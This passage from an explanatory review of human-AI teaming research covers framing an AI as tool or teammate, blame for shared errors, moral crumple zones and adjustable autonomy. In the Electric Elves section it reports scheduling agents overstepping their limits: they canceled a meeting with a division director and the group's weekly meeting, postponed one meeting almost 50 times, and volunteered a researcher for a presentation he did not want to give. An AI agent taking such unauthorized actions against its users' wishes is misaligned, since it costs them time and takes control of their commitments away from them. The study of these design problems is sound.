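Descriptions that don't mention a team can also affect behavior. In a second study using the videos about machines, tools and companions, 604 people answered hard factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system. Some of its answers contradicted themselves, for example by stating that people could dive at a sunken city and then that diving there was banned. People who had watched the "machine" video were less likely to accept such answers. This suggests they were more vigilant, but half of the self-contradictory answers were correct, so rejecting them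 was not always appropriate.

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 people in India and the United States write short essays with an AI that suggested text. Some participants first saw a chart of the AI's supposed views on subjects such as religion and security. Seeing the chart reduced the share of the essay that came from the AI by an average of 20 percent, even though most of the suggestions were neutral toward the values in the chart.

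A simple description therefore changed how people used a working system, which the teammate label has rarely been shown to do. The experiment can show that people relied on the AI less, but the reliance ratios don't apply to it because the essays, on topics such as a favorite food or holiday, had no right answers.

### When the person and the machine disagree

Reliance matters most when a person and a machine reach different conclusions. In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) propose that the kind of conflict depends on how the person thinks of the machine. Someone who sees the machine as an advanced tool will treat the disagreement as a technical question of which data to use and how to weigh them. Someone who sees it as a humanlike teammate may interpret the disagreement as a clash over the team's goals and feel that the machine is unsupportive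 or neglecting its role.

Suppose a route planner recommends that a pilot turn back while she wants to continue toward a convoy under attack. If she thinks of the planner as a tool, she may check whether it has overestimated the fuel she needs. If she thinks of it as a teammate, she may conclude that it doesn't care about the convoy, which could lead her to reject good advice for a bad reason. She might also accept bad advice because she believes the planner's intentions are good. The theory allows for both errors, so it doesn't predict whether calling the planner a "teammate" would raise or lower either reliance ratio.

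Matthews and colleagues call the theory preliminary because researchers have had few humanlike conflicts between people and machines to study. They cite some evidence that social qualities matter, including a simulated mission in which fighter pilots collaborated better with an automated teammate that communicated benevolently. The remedy they propose depends on the type of dispute. A display of the fuel calculation could settle the technical dispute, but a pilot who thinks the planner has misunderstood the mission needs to be able to discuss the mission with it.

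## Who gets the credit and the blame

If the pilot follows the planner's advice and the mission fails, people will ask whose fault it was. That question has several meanings, and the answer can depend on which one is meant. Experiments on how people divide fault between a human and a machine also seem to conflict. In some, people blame the machine, while in others the person takes more responsibility than she would with a human partner.

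### Four kinds of responsibility in one crash

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) summarizes what federal investigators first reported. The software failed to recognize the pedestrian. The automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver failed to brake in time, and video showed her glancing down at her lap.

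Anything that made a difference to the outcome has *causal responsibility* for it, including the software, the decision to disable the braking and the driver's inattention. Things that nobody would hold to account can have it too. Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, point out that people can blame a forest fire for forcing residents from their homes without thinking that anyone deserves punishment.

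*Moral blame* adds the judgment that someone acted badly and deserves criticism. One could blame the driver for looking away, or managers for relying on a bored person to catch the software's mistakes.

*Legal liability* is what a court can impose, and it depends on the law as well as the facts. Awad and Levine report that a county prosecutor's investigation cleared Uber of criminal charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

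*Felt responsibility* is a person's sense that it is her job to achieve the result. An engineer may feel guilty about a crash without being charged, and a safety driver may feel that the car is mainly responsible for watching for pedestrians. People feel this responsibility before anything goes wrong, so it can affect how carefully they work.

Shneiderman's premise that only humans are responsible concerns moral blame and legal liability, so it is compatible with software having helped cause a death. Many experiments combine two or more kinds of responsibility (moral, legal and causal) in one score, which makes their results harder to compare.

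### A loan error with a human or an AI partner

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, April 2026) reported four experiments in which participants imagined assessing loan applications at a bank, or read about an employee who did. The partner was either a colleague or an AI system. Participants then learned that an investigation had found the team responsible for an error, but the story gave no indication of which partner had made it.

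They divided the responsibility by moving a slider. In the table, 100 means that the participant or the named employee bore all of it, and 50 means an even split.

| Study and sample | Error | Person judged | AI partner | Human partner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 (602 people) | Falsified client information | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
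| 2 (same sample) | Wrong file numbers | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 (296 people) | Loans too large to repay | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 (601 people) | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |
| 4 (same sample) | Discriminatory lending | An employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |

The human's share of the responsibility was 7 to 13 points higher when the partner was an AI rather than another person. Even people judging themselves showed this effect, although they could have blamed the AI without hurting a colleague. In the first study, people with an AI partner still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI, but in the third and fourth studies they took more than half themselves.

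In the second study, participants divided the blame in much the same way whether the error was serious (falsified records that caused clients financial hardship) or minor (misnumbered files that gave another team some extra work).

Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less autonomous than a human colleague. An AI works within the instructions and limits people set for it, while a loan officer can question or override a recommendation. In the second study, they also asked participants which partner had more freedom to plan the work, make decisions alone and choose how to do things. On the same kind of slider, the human scored about 71 when paired with an AI and 53 when paired with another human. In a statistical analysis, this difference in perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 points of the overall 12.2-point gap, leaving 6.8 points unexplained.

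They also tested two other explanations. The first was that AI makes employees feel dispensable, so they compensate by taking ownership of mistakes. In the third study, however, people with an AI partner did not feel significantly more threatened, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. The fourth study tested the second explanation, mind perception. Participants rated the AI lower than a human colleague on abilities such as making plans and telling right from wrong, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that people care more about what the AI is free to do in its role than about its mental abilities.

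The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. The researchers measured perceived autonomy rather than varying it, and they did so after participants had assigned responsibility. Someone who has just held the employee responsible may say that the employee had more freedom in order to be consistent. The comparison with mind perception is also uneven, because participants compared the two partners on a slider for the autonomy and responsibility questions but rated only one partner, on a seven-point scale, for the mind questions. No study included both the autonomy and the mind questions.

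The scores also mix several kinds of responsibility. In the second study, each score averaged answers about whom the outcome depended on, who was most responsible, and who should take most of the punishment. Punishing an AI is hard to imagine, so the last question may have raised the human's share. Participants in the first study judged only who was more responsible, and that study found the smallest gap.

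All the cases were imaginary and came from one industry. The researchers did not preregister the studies (publicly commit to their methods and analyses in advance), though they released their data and code. Participants also had no way to blame the bank's managers or the AI's supplier, whom many people might blame first.

### Cars with two drivers

In experiments by Awad and Levine, participants rated each party separately. They read about cars with a primary driver, who steers, and a secondary driver, who monitors and can take over. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In every story a pedestrian dies. In some, the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver makes a mistake. In others, the primary driver stays on a fatal course and the secondary driver fails to intervene, so both make a mistake.

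When only one driver made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In the first study, with 786 people, making the mistake added about 64 points to a driver's score on a 100-point scale combining blame and causal responsibility. When both made mistakes, the human scored about 17 points higher than the machine in each of the first two studies.

The machine's rating depended on its partner even when it behaved the same way. A machine that stayed on the fatal course scored 68 if its backup was also a machine and 57 if its backup was human. In the second study, a fully automated car scored 76, but a machine sharing control with a human scored 60 as the primary driver and 49 as the secondary one.

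These ratings show whether participants hold the AI less responsible or the human more responsible. A slider between two partners hides this difference because any responsibility taken from the AI automatically goes to the human. Awad and Levine attribute the difference in their studies to participants blaming the machine less. The same could explain part of the gap in the bank studies.

The size of the difference also varied. It was about 11 points when participants read realistic newspaper articles about the crash, but only 2.6 points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read such articles. The direction was consistent, but jurors drawn from the general public might show much less bias than the early studies suggest.

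Blame also doesn't closely follow how much control people think the driver had. In another study of partly automated driving, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants blamed the driver most even though they recognized that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

### A robot called Chip

The bank and car studies both used written stories. *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004) describes an earlier experiment in which 292 students each worked with a partner named Chip for about 20 minutes. The student read out a list of parts, Chip said which drawer each was in, and the student put the parts into bins on Chip's tray. The researchers planned some of the problems, such as a shortage of green connectors. Afterwards every pair received the same scores, from 72 to 100 percent, so every student had some success and some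 failure to explain.

Chip was a man, a robot in a denim shirt and baseball cap, or the same robot in a metallic box. The man who played the human Chip also secretly operated the robot and spoke for it. Written instructions described Chip as the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor.

Replacing the man with a robot made almost no difference to responsibility. On a seven-point scale, students' felt responsibility averaged 4.81 with the man and 4.83 with the robots, and the blame they gave Chip averaged 3.27 and 3.34. These results are quite unlike those of the bank studies. But the errors here were minor, and few people would worry about their own guilt over a missing connector. Students also rated their own responsibility and Chip's blame on separate scales.

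Students felt more responsible with the boxy robot than with the humanlike one (5.02 against 4.64), and most responsible when the boxy robot was their subordinate. Hinds and colleagues suggest making a robot look like a machine where people need to stay alert to its mistakes. They had argued before the study that a person can rely on a robot without giving up responsibility for the task, and the students' reliance on Chip was indeed almost unrelated to how responsible they felt.

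### Why some machines take the blame

The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot called Robovie miscounted a participant's score in a scavenger hunt and withheld a $20 prize. Most participants argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In interviews, 65 percent said that Robovie was at least partly to blame.

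Robovie was the scorekeeper, and participants could see that it was wrong, but the loan story did not specify the source of the error. Evidence of a particular mistake seems to outweigh any general tendency to hold humans responsible, as it did when one of the two drivers swerved into the pedestrian. Participants in the scavenger hunt had also lost a prize, which gave them a personal reason to be angry.

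Describing the machine as autonomous can also reverse the result. Researchers at NC State found that people usually blamed the human for an error when they heard that the human was operating the robot, but usually blamed the robot when they heard that it was autonomous and the human only monitored it. This fits Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation. They expect their own effect to reverse when an AI has broad authority or strict procedures limit the human.

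Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, studied a robot's autonomy and its transparency, meaning whether it explained what it did. When the robot was more autonomous, people gave it more of the credit and blame and took less themselves. Explanations mainly reduced the blame they placed on other people. A person who understands why a delivery robot stopped has less reason to suspect that a coworker set it up badly.

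The wish to look good can also lead people to blame the machine. In 1998, Youngme Moon and Clifford Nass found that people tended to take credit for good results and blame the computer for bad ones, but did so less when the computer seemed to have a personality like their own. This bias is probably stronger after a real success or failure than in a story about an imaginary bank. It may still have been present in the bank studies, where people judged themselves less responsible than another employee in the same position.

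Meier, Wylie and Laham observe in *Who's to Blame?* that earlier research concentrated on single agents or on machines under human supervision, and that little is known about harm to which a person and a machine contribute independently. For example, a pilot and a drone might each choose their own maneuvers and then collide.

### Credit

People might divide credit and blame by the same rule. For example, a programmer who thinks a coding agent did a third of the work could give it a third of the praise if the program succeeds and a third of the criticism if it fails. A self-serving programmer would give it less of the praise and more of the criticism. Someone who thinks machines cannot deserve praise or criticism would give it neither.

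The students who worked with Chip rated both credit and blame for the same task. The humanlike robot received more credit than the boxy one (4.50 versus 4.13) but about the same blame. The title of supervisor moved credit and blame in opposite directions.

| Robot's title | Credit given to the robot | Blame given to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | 4.47 | 3.13 |
| Peer | 4.39 | 3.07 |
| Supervisor | 4.08 | 3.83 |

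Hinds and colleagues compare this to the comic strip *Dilbert*, in which employees think their boss takes undeserved credit and causes most of the trouble. The robot supervisor did nothing to earn its rank, since it only had information about where the parts were. A robot with obviously superior knowledge might have received more credit. Students who gave Chip more credit also tended to give it more blame, but the correlation was only 0.18. It should have been stronger if students had assigned both credit and blame by how much Chip contributed.

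Writing and art raise the question of credit more directly, because someone's name goes on the result. In a 2025 survey, *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, Jessica He and colleagues asked knowledge workers how much credit a partner deserved for various contributions to a piece of writing. The workers consistently gave an AI less credit than a person for equivalent contributions. They also considered the kind and size of the contribution and who had taken the initiative.

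Similarly, people blamed a machine less than a human after a shared mistake. Both results may arise because people think the human made the important choices. But the survey did not cover failure and the bank studies did not cover success, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

Ziv Epstein and colleagues studied how people assign credit for an AI-generated portrait that sold at Christie's for more than $400,000. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), they found that people who saw the AI as more humanlike assigned it more responsibility. Describing the AI as an agent instead of a tool also changed how people divided credit among the humans involved. An artist who calls the software a collaborator may therefore give away some of her own credit. Sarkar's objection to "collaboration" concerns the same loss of credit, though he worries mainly about the workers who label the training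 data.

### Framing or kind of partner

Most of the evidence concerns whether a partner is a human or an AI, rather than whether people call the AI a teammate or a tool. Only the second question bears directly on what designers should call their machines.

| Study | What differed between the groups | Does it test framing? |
|---|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Human or AI partner | No, every group read about a team |
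| Awad and Levine | Human or machine in each driving role | No |
| NC State | Robot described as autonomous or human-operated | No, it varies the described autonomy |
| Hinds and colleagues | Human or robot, its appearance, and its title | Partly, through the title |
| Epstein and colleagues | AI described as an agent or a tool | Yes, but for credit for art |
| Wiles and colleagues | Documents said to come from a tool, an AI employee or a human employee | Yes, with "employee" instead of "teammate" |

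Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people judge a team with an AI member differently from a person using an AI tool. Their experiments cannot support this, because no participant read about a person using a tool. Participants might have assigned a loan officer who used "AI software" just as much of the responsibility as one who teamed with an AI, or more.

The experiments that did vary a title or label had mixed results. The robot Chip received almost the same credit and blame when it was called a peer, the closest of its titles to "teammate", as when it was called a subordinate. Wiles and colleagues found no significant overall effect of the label, but managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their charts held themselves less accountable for an AI employee's drafts than for a tool's. This is the opposite of what we would expect if working beside an AI always made people feel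 more responsible.

The two results are compatible, because the managers reported on their own accountability during a task, while people in the bank studies looked back on a harmful error. An employee could feel less responsible while checking an AI's work and then receive most of the blame for an error. This would be a bad combination for her employer, since feeling less responsible would make her less careful.

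### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. Here the person protects the technology, which keeps its reputation for reliability while the operator appears to be the part that failed.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot could no longer work normally and the pilots had to take over. The computer also no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but one of the junior pilots raised it.

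The cockpit's design then made recovery harder. The wings' angle, normally about 3 degrees, reached 41, which was so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action set off the alarm. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

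The official French report cited the crew's training and the aircraft's feedback to them as well as their responses. American news coverage focused on the pilots. One CNN story began with their confusion and only later explained that Airbus knew about the icing problem and was already replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish traces this pattern partly to regulation. A US rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does. Under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So when a confusing handover leads to an accident, only the pilot is considered at fault. Long hours of monitoring can also erode the skills needed to take over, as Bainbridge warned in 1983.

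She doesn't claim that the pilots were blameless. They had enough information to recover, and a trained crew should know how to respond to a stall. The concept is therefore hard to apply precisely, because one has to know how much blame the pilots deserved before saying they absorbed too much. Her argument is about public perceptions, not court judgments, and it rests on a few accidents she chose to illustrate it.

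She also describes a case in which the machine was blamed rather than its operators. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and a newspaper headline blamed a "Computer Mistake". The technicians had no way to see the malfunction. The publicity came nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Moral crumple zones seem more likely when an accident gets immediate publicity and an operator was visibly present.

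The experiments on shared-control cars support part of her argument, since people blame drivers even when they recognize that the drivers had less chance to act. But the teammate framing can't be the main cause of moral crumple zones. Nobody had presented the Airbus autopilot as the pilots' colleague, and the rule that puts the human in command is close to what advocates of supertools want. Keeping a person formally in control helps show who must answer for the result, but it is fair only if the person also has the information, time and practice to change that result.

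### What designers worry about

People who build AI systems have to decide who will answer for errors before any occur. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026), in *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies about when they used language models in their work, and spoke to 15 of them again. The distinction between tools and teammates emerged from what the participants said about control and responsibility, without the interviewers bringing up either one.

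Participants were comfortable when the model made suggestions and a person decided. One software engineer reported being accountable for the decision and needing to be able to stand behind it. Participants hesitated when a model contributed to the judgment itself. A user experience researcher said that when a model feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore." Some teams could not settle this question and so delayed or abandoned systems that worked well.

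Several of them still found teammate-like AI useful for brainstorming and early design, where the output was provisional and a person made the final choice. Teams also changed a model's role by narrowing its task or adding a review step. In one such case, an AI engineer said the breakthrough came from making the role clearer rather than making the model better.

This is good evidence of what worries practitioners at large companies, but it doesn't show that calling a model a teammate causes confusion about responsibility. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the teammate role by its "shared or ambiguous agency", so their definition already includes some uncertainty about who is responsible for errors. Human teams often avoid that uncertainty. For example, a junior lawyer can do most of the reasoning in a case while everyone knows which partner will sign the brief.

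Designers fear that nobody will own a shared mistake, but participants in the bank studies resolved the uncertainty by giving the human a larger share of the blame. Both can happen in a company that leaves ownership vague at the start and looks for a culprit later. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who can override the AI, which of its recommendations are mandatory, and how the system records them.

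A review step can satisfy such a policy without giving the reviewer much control. Suppose a bank requires a loan officer to approve every recommendation an AI makes, and sends her 400 in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. Her role is clear and her name is on every decision, but she has little chance of noticing that the AI treats some neighborhoods unfairly.

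## Adjusting a machine's autonomy during a task

The loan officer would have more than 72 seconds for each case if the AI approved routine loans itself and sent her only the doubtful ones. It might send her fewer on a busy day, and she might ask to see every case after the AI made several mistakes. Engineers call this adjustable autonomy, a design in which the machine's share of the decisions can change during a task.

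A machine with a fixed level of autonomy may suit neither camp. A pilot might want to steer a drone closely while it passes over a friendly convoy, then have to ignore it for twenty minutes while she deals with a threat. A drone that only follows orders would be little use to her during those twenty minutes, and one that always acts on its own initiative would be dangerous over the convoy. She needs a drone that can switch between close direction and independence, and someone or something has to decide when it switches.

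### Who changes the level

The National Academies distinguish *adaptable* automation, where the person changes the level of automation while the system is running, from *adaptive* automation, where the system changes its own level based on the time, the person's performance or condition, or some other signal. *What to Automate* (2013) points out that an aircraft autopilot is adaptable because the pilot can adjust it whenever she likes. A car that takes over the steering when the driver looks away from the road is adaptive.

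Advocates of supertools have reason to prefer adaptable systems, which let the person choose how much the machine does. An adaptive system makes that choice itself, more like a colleague who notices that you are swamped and takes over a task. But not all teaming researchers want adaptive systems. NASA, for example, requires that the operator be able to reassign functions, which calls for adaptable automation.

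Adaptable and adaptive systems can both add to a person's workload. With an adaptable system, the person must decide how much help to accept, and she may have to do it when she is busiest. An adaptive system makes that decision for her but can return work to her at a bad time. *Adaptive automation* (2018), a driving experiment, compared automation that took over the steering while drivers were visually distracted with automation that drove until they were distracted and then forced them back into control. Drivers reported the lowest workload when the automation took over during distraction. However, the automated steering never failed in this experiment, so drivers could safely ignore it.

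Both also make people less aware of the work they have handed over. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, people with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer than people with less to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect. More automation improves performance while it works but may worsen performance when it fails.

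Surprise is mainly a problem for adaptive systems, in which the software changes the settings. The user may miss a change and go on working as before. When she changes a setting herself, she at least knows about it at the time.

### Experiments with simulated drones

Adaptive automation seems to help on average. In *Teaming With Technology*, Jessica Johnson (2025) pooled studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. The reason it helps is less clear. Gloria Calhoun and her colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory ran the most informative experiments on this question.

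*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reviews a series of experiments using a simulation in which one person supervises several drones, assigning their targets, changing their routes and analyzing the images they send back. In one experiment, the software raised or lowered the automation of the image analysis according to how well the person was doing on five types of task. People did better on the image analysis and on other tasks than they did with a fixed level of automation, and they preferred the adaptive version.

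The software raised the level of automation more often than it lowered it, because more automation improved people's scores, and better scores made it harder to meet the conditions for reducing the automation. The researchers then made those conditions easier to meet. People still analyzed images faster and more accurately than with a fixed level, and the software tended to keep them at a lower level, where they were less likely to become complacent.

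These gains might have come from change itself, which could keep people alert whether or not it suits their needs. To test this, the researchers compared software that responded to performance with software that changed the level of autonomy on a timer. Among 24 participants, the two groups' performance did not differ significantly, but an experiment this small could easily miss a modest benefit from responding to performance. The groups also differed in how often the level changed, so Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) recommended a follow-up that matches participants on this.

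Another experiment compared adaptive automation with adaptable automation. People who set the level themselves did slightly better at detecting changes on the display, perhaps because making the choice kept them involved. They also took slightly longer to analyze each image, which fits the idea that managing automation takes effort. Their choices depended partly on personality. Highly extraverted people chose a level that let the software act unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people chose one that required their consent.

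Giving operators a choice doesn't always help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), operators who could choose how much the automation explained about itself used its advice no more accurately than operators with a fixed setting.

Performance also differs between fixed levels of autonomy. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), people correctly identified significantly fewer targets when they worked manually than when the software acted with their consent (p = 0.001) or acted unless they vetoed it (p = 0.015). An adaptive system therefore has to outperform the best fixed level to be worth the surprises it causes.

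Automation can surprise people when its level differs between jobs. People in the drone simulation assigned targets and then rerouted the drones. They did better when both jobs had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Ruff and Calhoun think that people working with mixed levels sometimes acted on a false belief about what the automation would do. If so, a system that finely adjusts the automation of each job could confuse people enough to cancel its benefits.

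The rule for switching can also reward the wrong behavior. In the earlier experiments, many participants admitted neglecting the images, the most important task, for simpler jobs that often took a single click. Good scores on the easy jobs kept the automation low, so participants got less help with the images. In *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, Miller (2013) tested a rule that gave more weight to important tasks. Among 32 participants, the new rule did not significantly change overall performance, but people using it were significantly less surprised by what the automation did. They also tended to think its changes matched how well they were doing.

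### The Electric Elves

The participants in these simulations were always at their screens. The people an office assistant works with may be in a meeting, on a train or asleep, so it also has to decide what to do when nobody answers its question.

In 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute gave everyone in their group a software agent and called the agents the Electric Elves. Each agent, named Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant, could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. Its most frequent and most difficult task was to judge whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user usually knew, but asking her constantly would have been a nuisance. Friday could track her location but could only guess her intentions.

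Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe what went wrong. The first version learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room with no idea whether the user was coming. The researchers then gave it a limit of five minutes, after which it made the decision itself. This led to worse trouble:

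- One Friday canceled a meeting with the division director because it had drawn too general a rule from a few examples.
- Another canceled the group's weekly research meeting when its five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Milind Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

Waiting indefinitely had wasted colleagues' time, and the time limit forced Friday to make decisions it was bad at. No single time limit would have solved both problems, because a wrong guess about lunch does much less harm than a wrong guess about the director.

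### How long to wait for an answer

Scerri and his colleagues replaced the fixed limit with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy. This is a planned sequence of who holds the decision and for how long, and it can include steps that buy more time. One such strategy is to give the user five minutes and then let the agent decide. They compare strategies by expected utility, the average value a strategy would produce if the same situation occurred many times. For "ask, then act at time T", it is:

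EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + N(T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

- **EU** is the expected utility of the strategy.
- **t** is the time since the agent asked, and **T** is the time at which it takes the decision back.
- **P(t)** is the probability density of an answer at time t, which describes how likely the person is to answer around then.
- **N(T)** is the probability that she has not answered by time T.
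- **Q_H(t)** and **Q_A(t)** are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions at time t, counting the harm that a wrong decision would do.
- **W(t)** is the cost to the team of having waited until time t.

The integral adds up the cases in which the person answers in time, and the rest of the formula covers those in which she doesn't. The formula also describes acting now, where T is zero, and asking and waiting, where the agent never takes the decision back.

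In an invented example, Friday has to tell a group whether its user is coming. The user's decision is worth 100 points and Friday's guess is worth 50. She takes ten minutes on average to answer, and her chance of answering in the next minute stays the same however long Friday has waited. Waiting t minutes subtracts 0.3 × t² points, so ten minutes subtracts 30 points and twenty minutes subtracts 120.

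If Friday acts now, it gets 50 points. If it asks and waits, it gets 100 points minus the average penalty for waiting. For answers of this kind, the average of t² is twice the square of the average time, or 200, so the average penalty is 60 points and Friday gets an average of 40.

If Friday asks and waits up to ten minutes before acting, there is a 63.2 percent chance that she answers first. The delay then takes off an average of 7.6 points, leaving 92.4. In the other 36.8 percent of cases, Friday's guess is worth 50 points minus the 30 already lost, or 20. The strategy is therefore worth 0.632 × 92.4 + 0.368 × 20, or about 66 points, the best of the three.

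The answer depends on how quickly she responds. Scerri and colleagues found that their users took about five minutes to respond at a workstation and an hour on a handheld device.

| Average time to answer | Act now | Ask and wait | Ask, then act after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50 | 85 | 84 |
| 10 minutes | 50 | 40 | 66 |
| 60 minutes | 50 | −2,060 | 31 |

Each strategy is best in one row. The loss in the last row is huge because the harm from waiting keeps growing in this example, whereas the researchers' model has a deadline after which waiting does no further harm.

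Friday could also choose a better time limit than ten minutes. It should take the decision back when waiting another minute would lose more points than it is likely to gain. In the middle row, she has roughly a 10 percent chance of answering in any minute, and her answer would be worth 50 points more than Friday's, so waiting a minute gains about 5 points. After about 8 minutes and 20 seconds, waiting another minute loses more than that. In the last row, Friday should take over after less than a minute and a half. Asking would then gain only about half a point over acting at once, which is hardly enough to justify interrupting her.

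A time limit on the user's answer makes sense only if waiting becomes more harmful, or an answer becomes less likely, as time passes. Otherwise, Friday would have no reason to take the decision back, because nothing would have changed since it asked.

Friday can also postpone the meeting to give the user more time to answer. This annoys everyone a little but delays the greater inconvenience of keeping them waiting in a room. Postponing is most useful when the user is moderately likely to answer soon. The extra time is unnecessary if she is almost certain to answer and wasted if she is very unlikely to. When it plans ahead, Friday also favors one long postponement over dozens of short ones.

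The researchers built these trade-offs into Friday with a Markov decision process, a method for calculating the best action in every situation when the results are uncertain. The process covered 2,800 possible situations for each meeting. A wrong cancellation carried a heavy penalty, and Friday could postpone the same meeting no more than three times.

Ten people used this version heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays without being told to. Scerri and colleagues report that it never repeated the earlier disasters and that its mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. These results are encouraging, but the users included the researchers themselves, and nobody ran a simpler system alongside it for comparison. For choosing who would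 present at research meetings, three lines of code that asked the team leader and later acted gave nearly the same results as the elaborate method. The stakes and people's habits hardly varied from week to week, so the simple code was enough.

Some users also adapted to the agents by arriving a minute or two early, so that Friday would not treat them as late and postpone the meeting. Others disliked having their location posted on a web page all day. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008), in *Electric Elves*, count privacy and office social norms, which the formula leaves out, among the project's main lessons.

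The researchers also assumed that any answer a user gave was correct, and they treated each decision separately. But a loan officer with 400 questions waiting will answer most of them late and may answer many badly.

### Asking and acting in today's software agents

Developers of AI agents must also decide when an agent should ask the user and when it should act on its own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role.

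| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it fails, meets a risky situation or needs permission |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its logs or switch it off |

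On a scale that uses names such as "consultant" and "collaborator" for the user's role, OpenAI's Operator, which used a web browser on people's behalf, and the coding agent Devin were rated level 2 and level 4 respectively in 2025. The names are easy to confuse, because another scale described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses them for the AI's role. That paper also separates autonomy from capability, which is how well an agent performs on tests. A company can therefore keep a very capable agent at level 2, and its designers can let users raise or lower the level during a task.

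A level 4 agent can still repeat either of Friday's early mistakes. Suppose a coding agent has moved a company's customer records to a new database, and at 2 a.m., while the programmer is asleep, it asks permission to delete the old copy. The agent should wait until morning, because a wrong deletion could be a disaster and the delay matters little when it can work on something else. Now suppose an agent at the same level wants to restart a server because the company's payment service has stopped. Customers are leaving by the minute, and a restart does little harm even if it doesn't help, so the agent should probably ask and then act if nobody replies within a few minutes.

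*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) helps explain the difference by separating an agent's *autonomy* (how control and review are divided between the person and the agent) from its *agency* (how much it can do). Whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approves it, so a deletion is just as permanent after the programmer has clicked "yes". In the formula, an irreversible action lowers the value of any decision that might be wrong, most of all for the party more likely to be wrong.

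Feng and colleagues leave open how designers can stop users at level 4 from losing interest and giving meaningless approvals. The transfer-of-control model offers a starting point, since asking is worthwhile only if the person's decision is better than the agent's. A person who approves everything without reading it only adds delay. A company could mix a few deliberately bad requests in with the real ones and count how many its staff reject. If they reject hardly any, the agent should ask fewer questions, or the company should give people more time to answer them.

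### One scale for several kinds of help

Coactive design researchers object that levels of autonomy neglect interdependence, and their objection applies to software agents too. An agent at level 4 might stop because it lacks permission, because it lacks a fact, or because it can't do the next step. The user can give permission with a button. The agent may be able to get a missing fact from a colleague or a file without disturbing the user. If the agent can't do the next step, the user has to take over, and she needs time and a clear account of the work so far. A designer who knows only that the agent is at level 4 can't tell whether to build a permission button, a way to look up facts, or a handover process.

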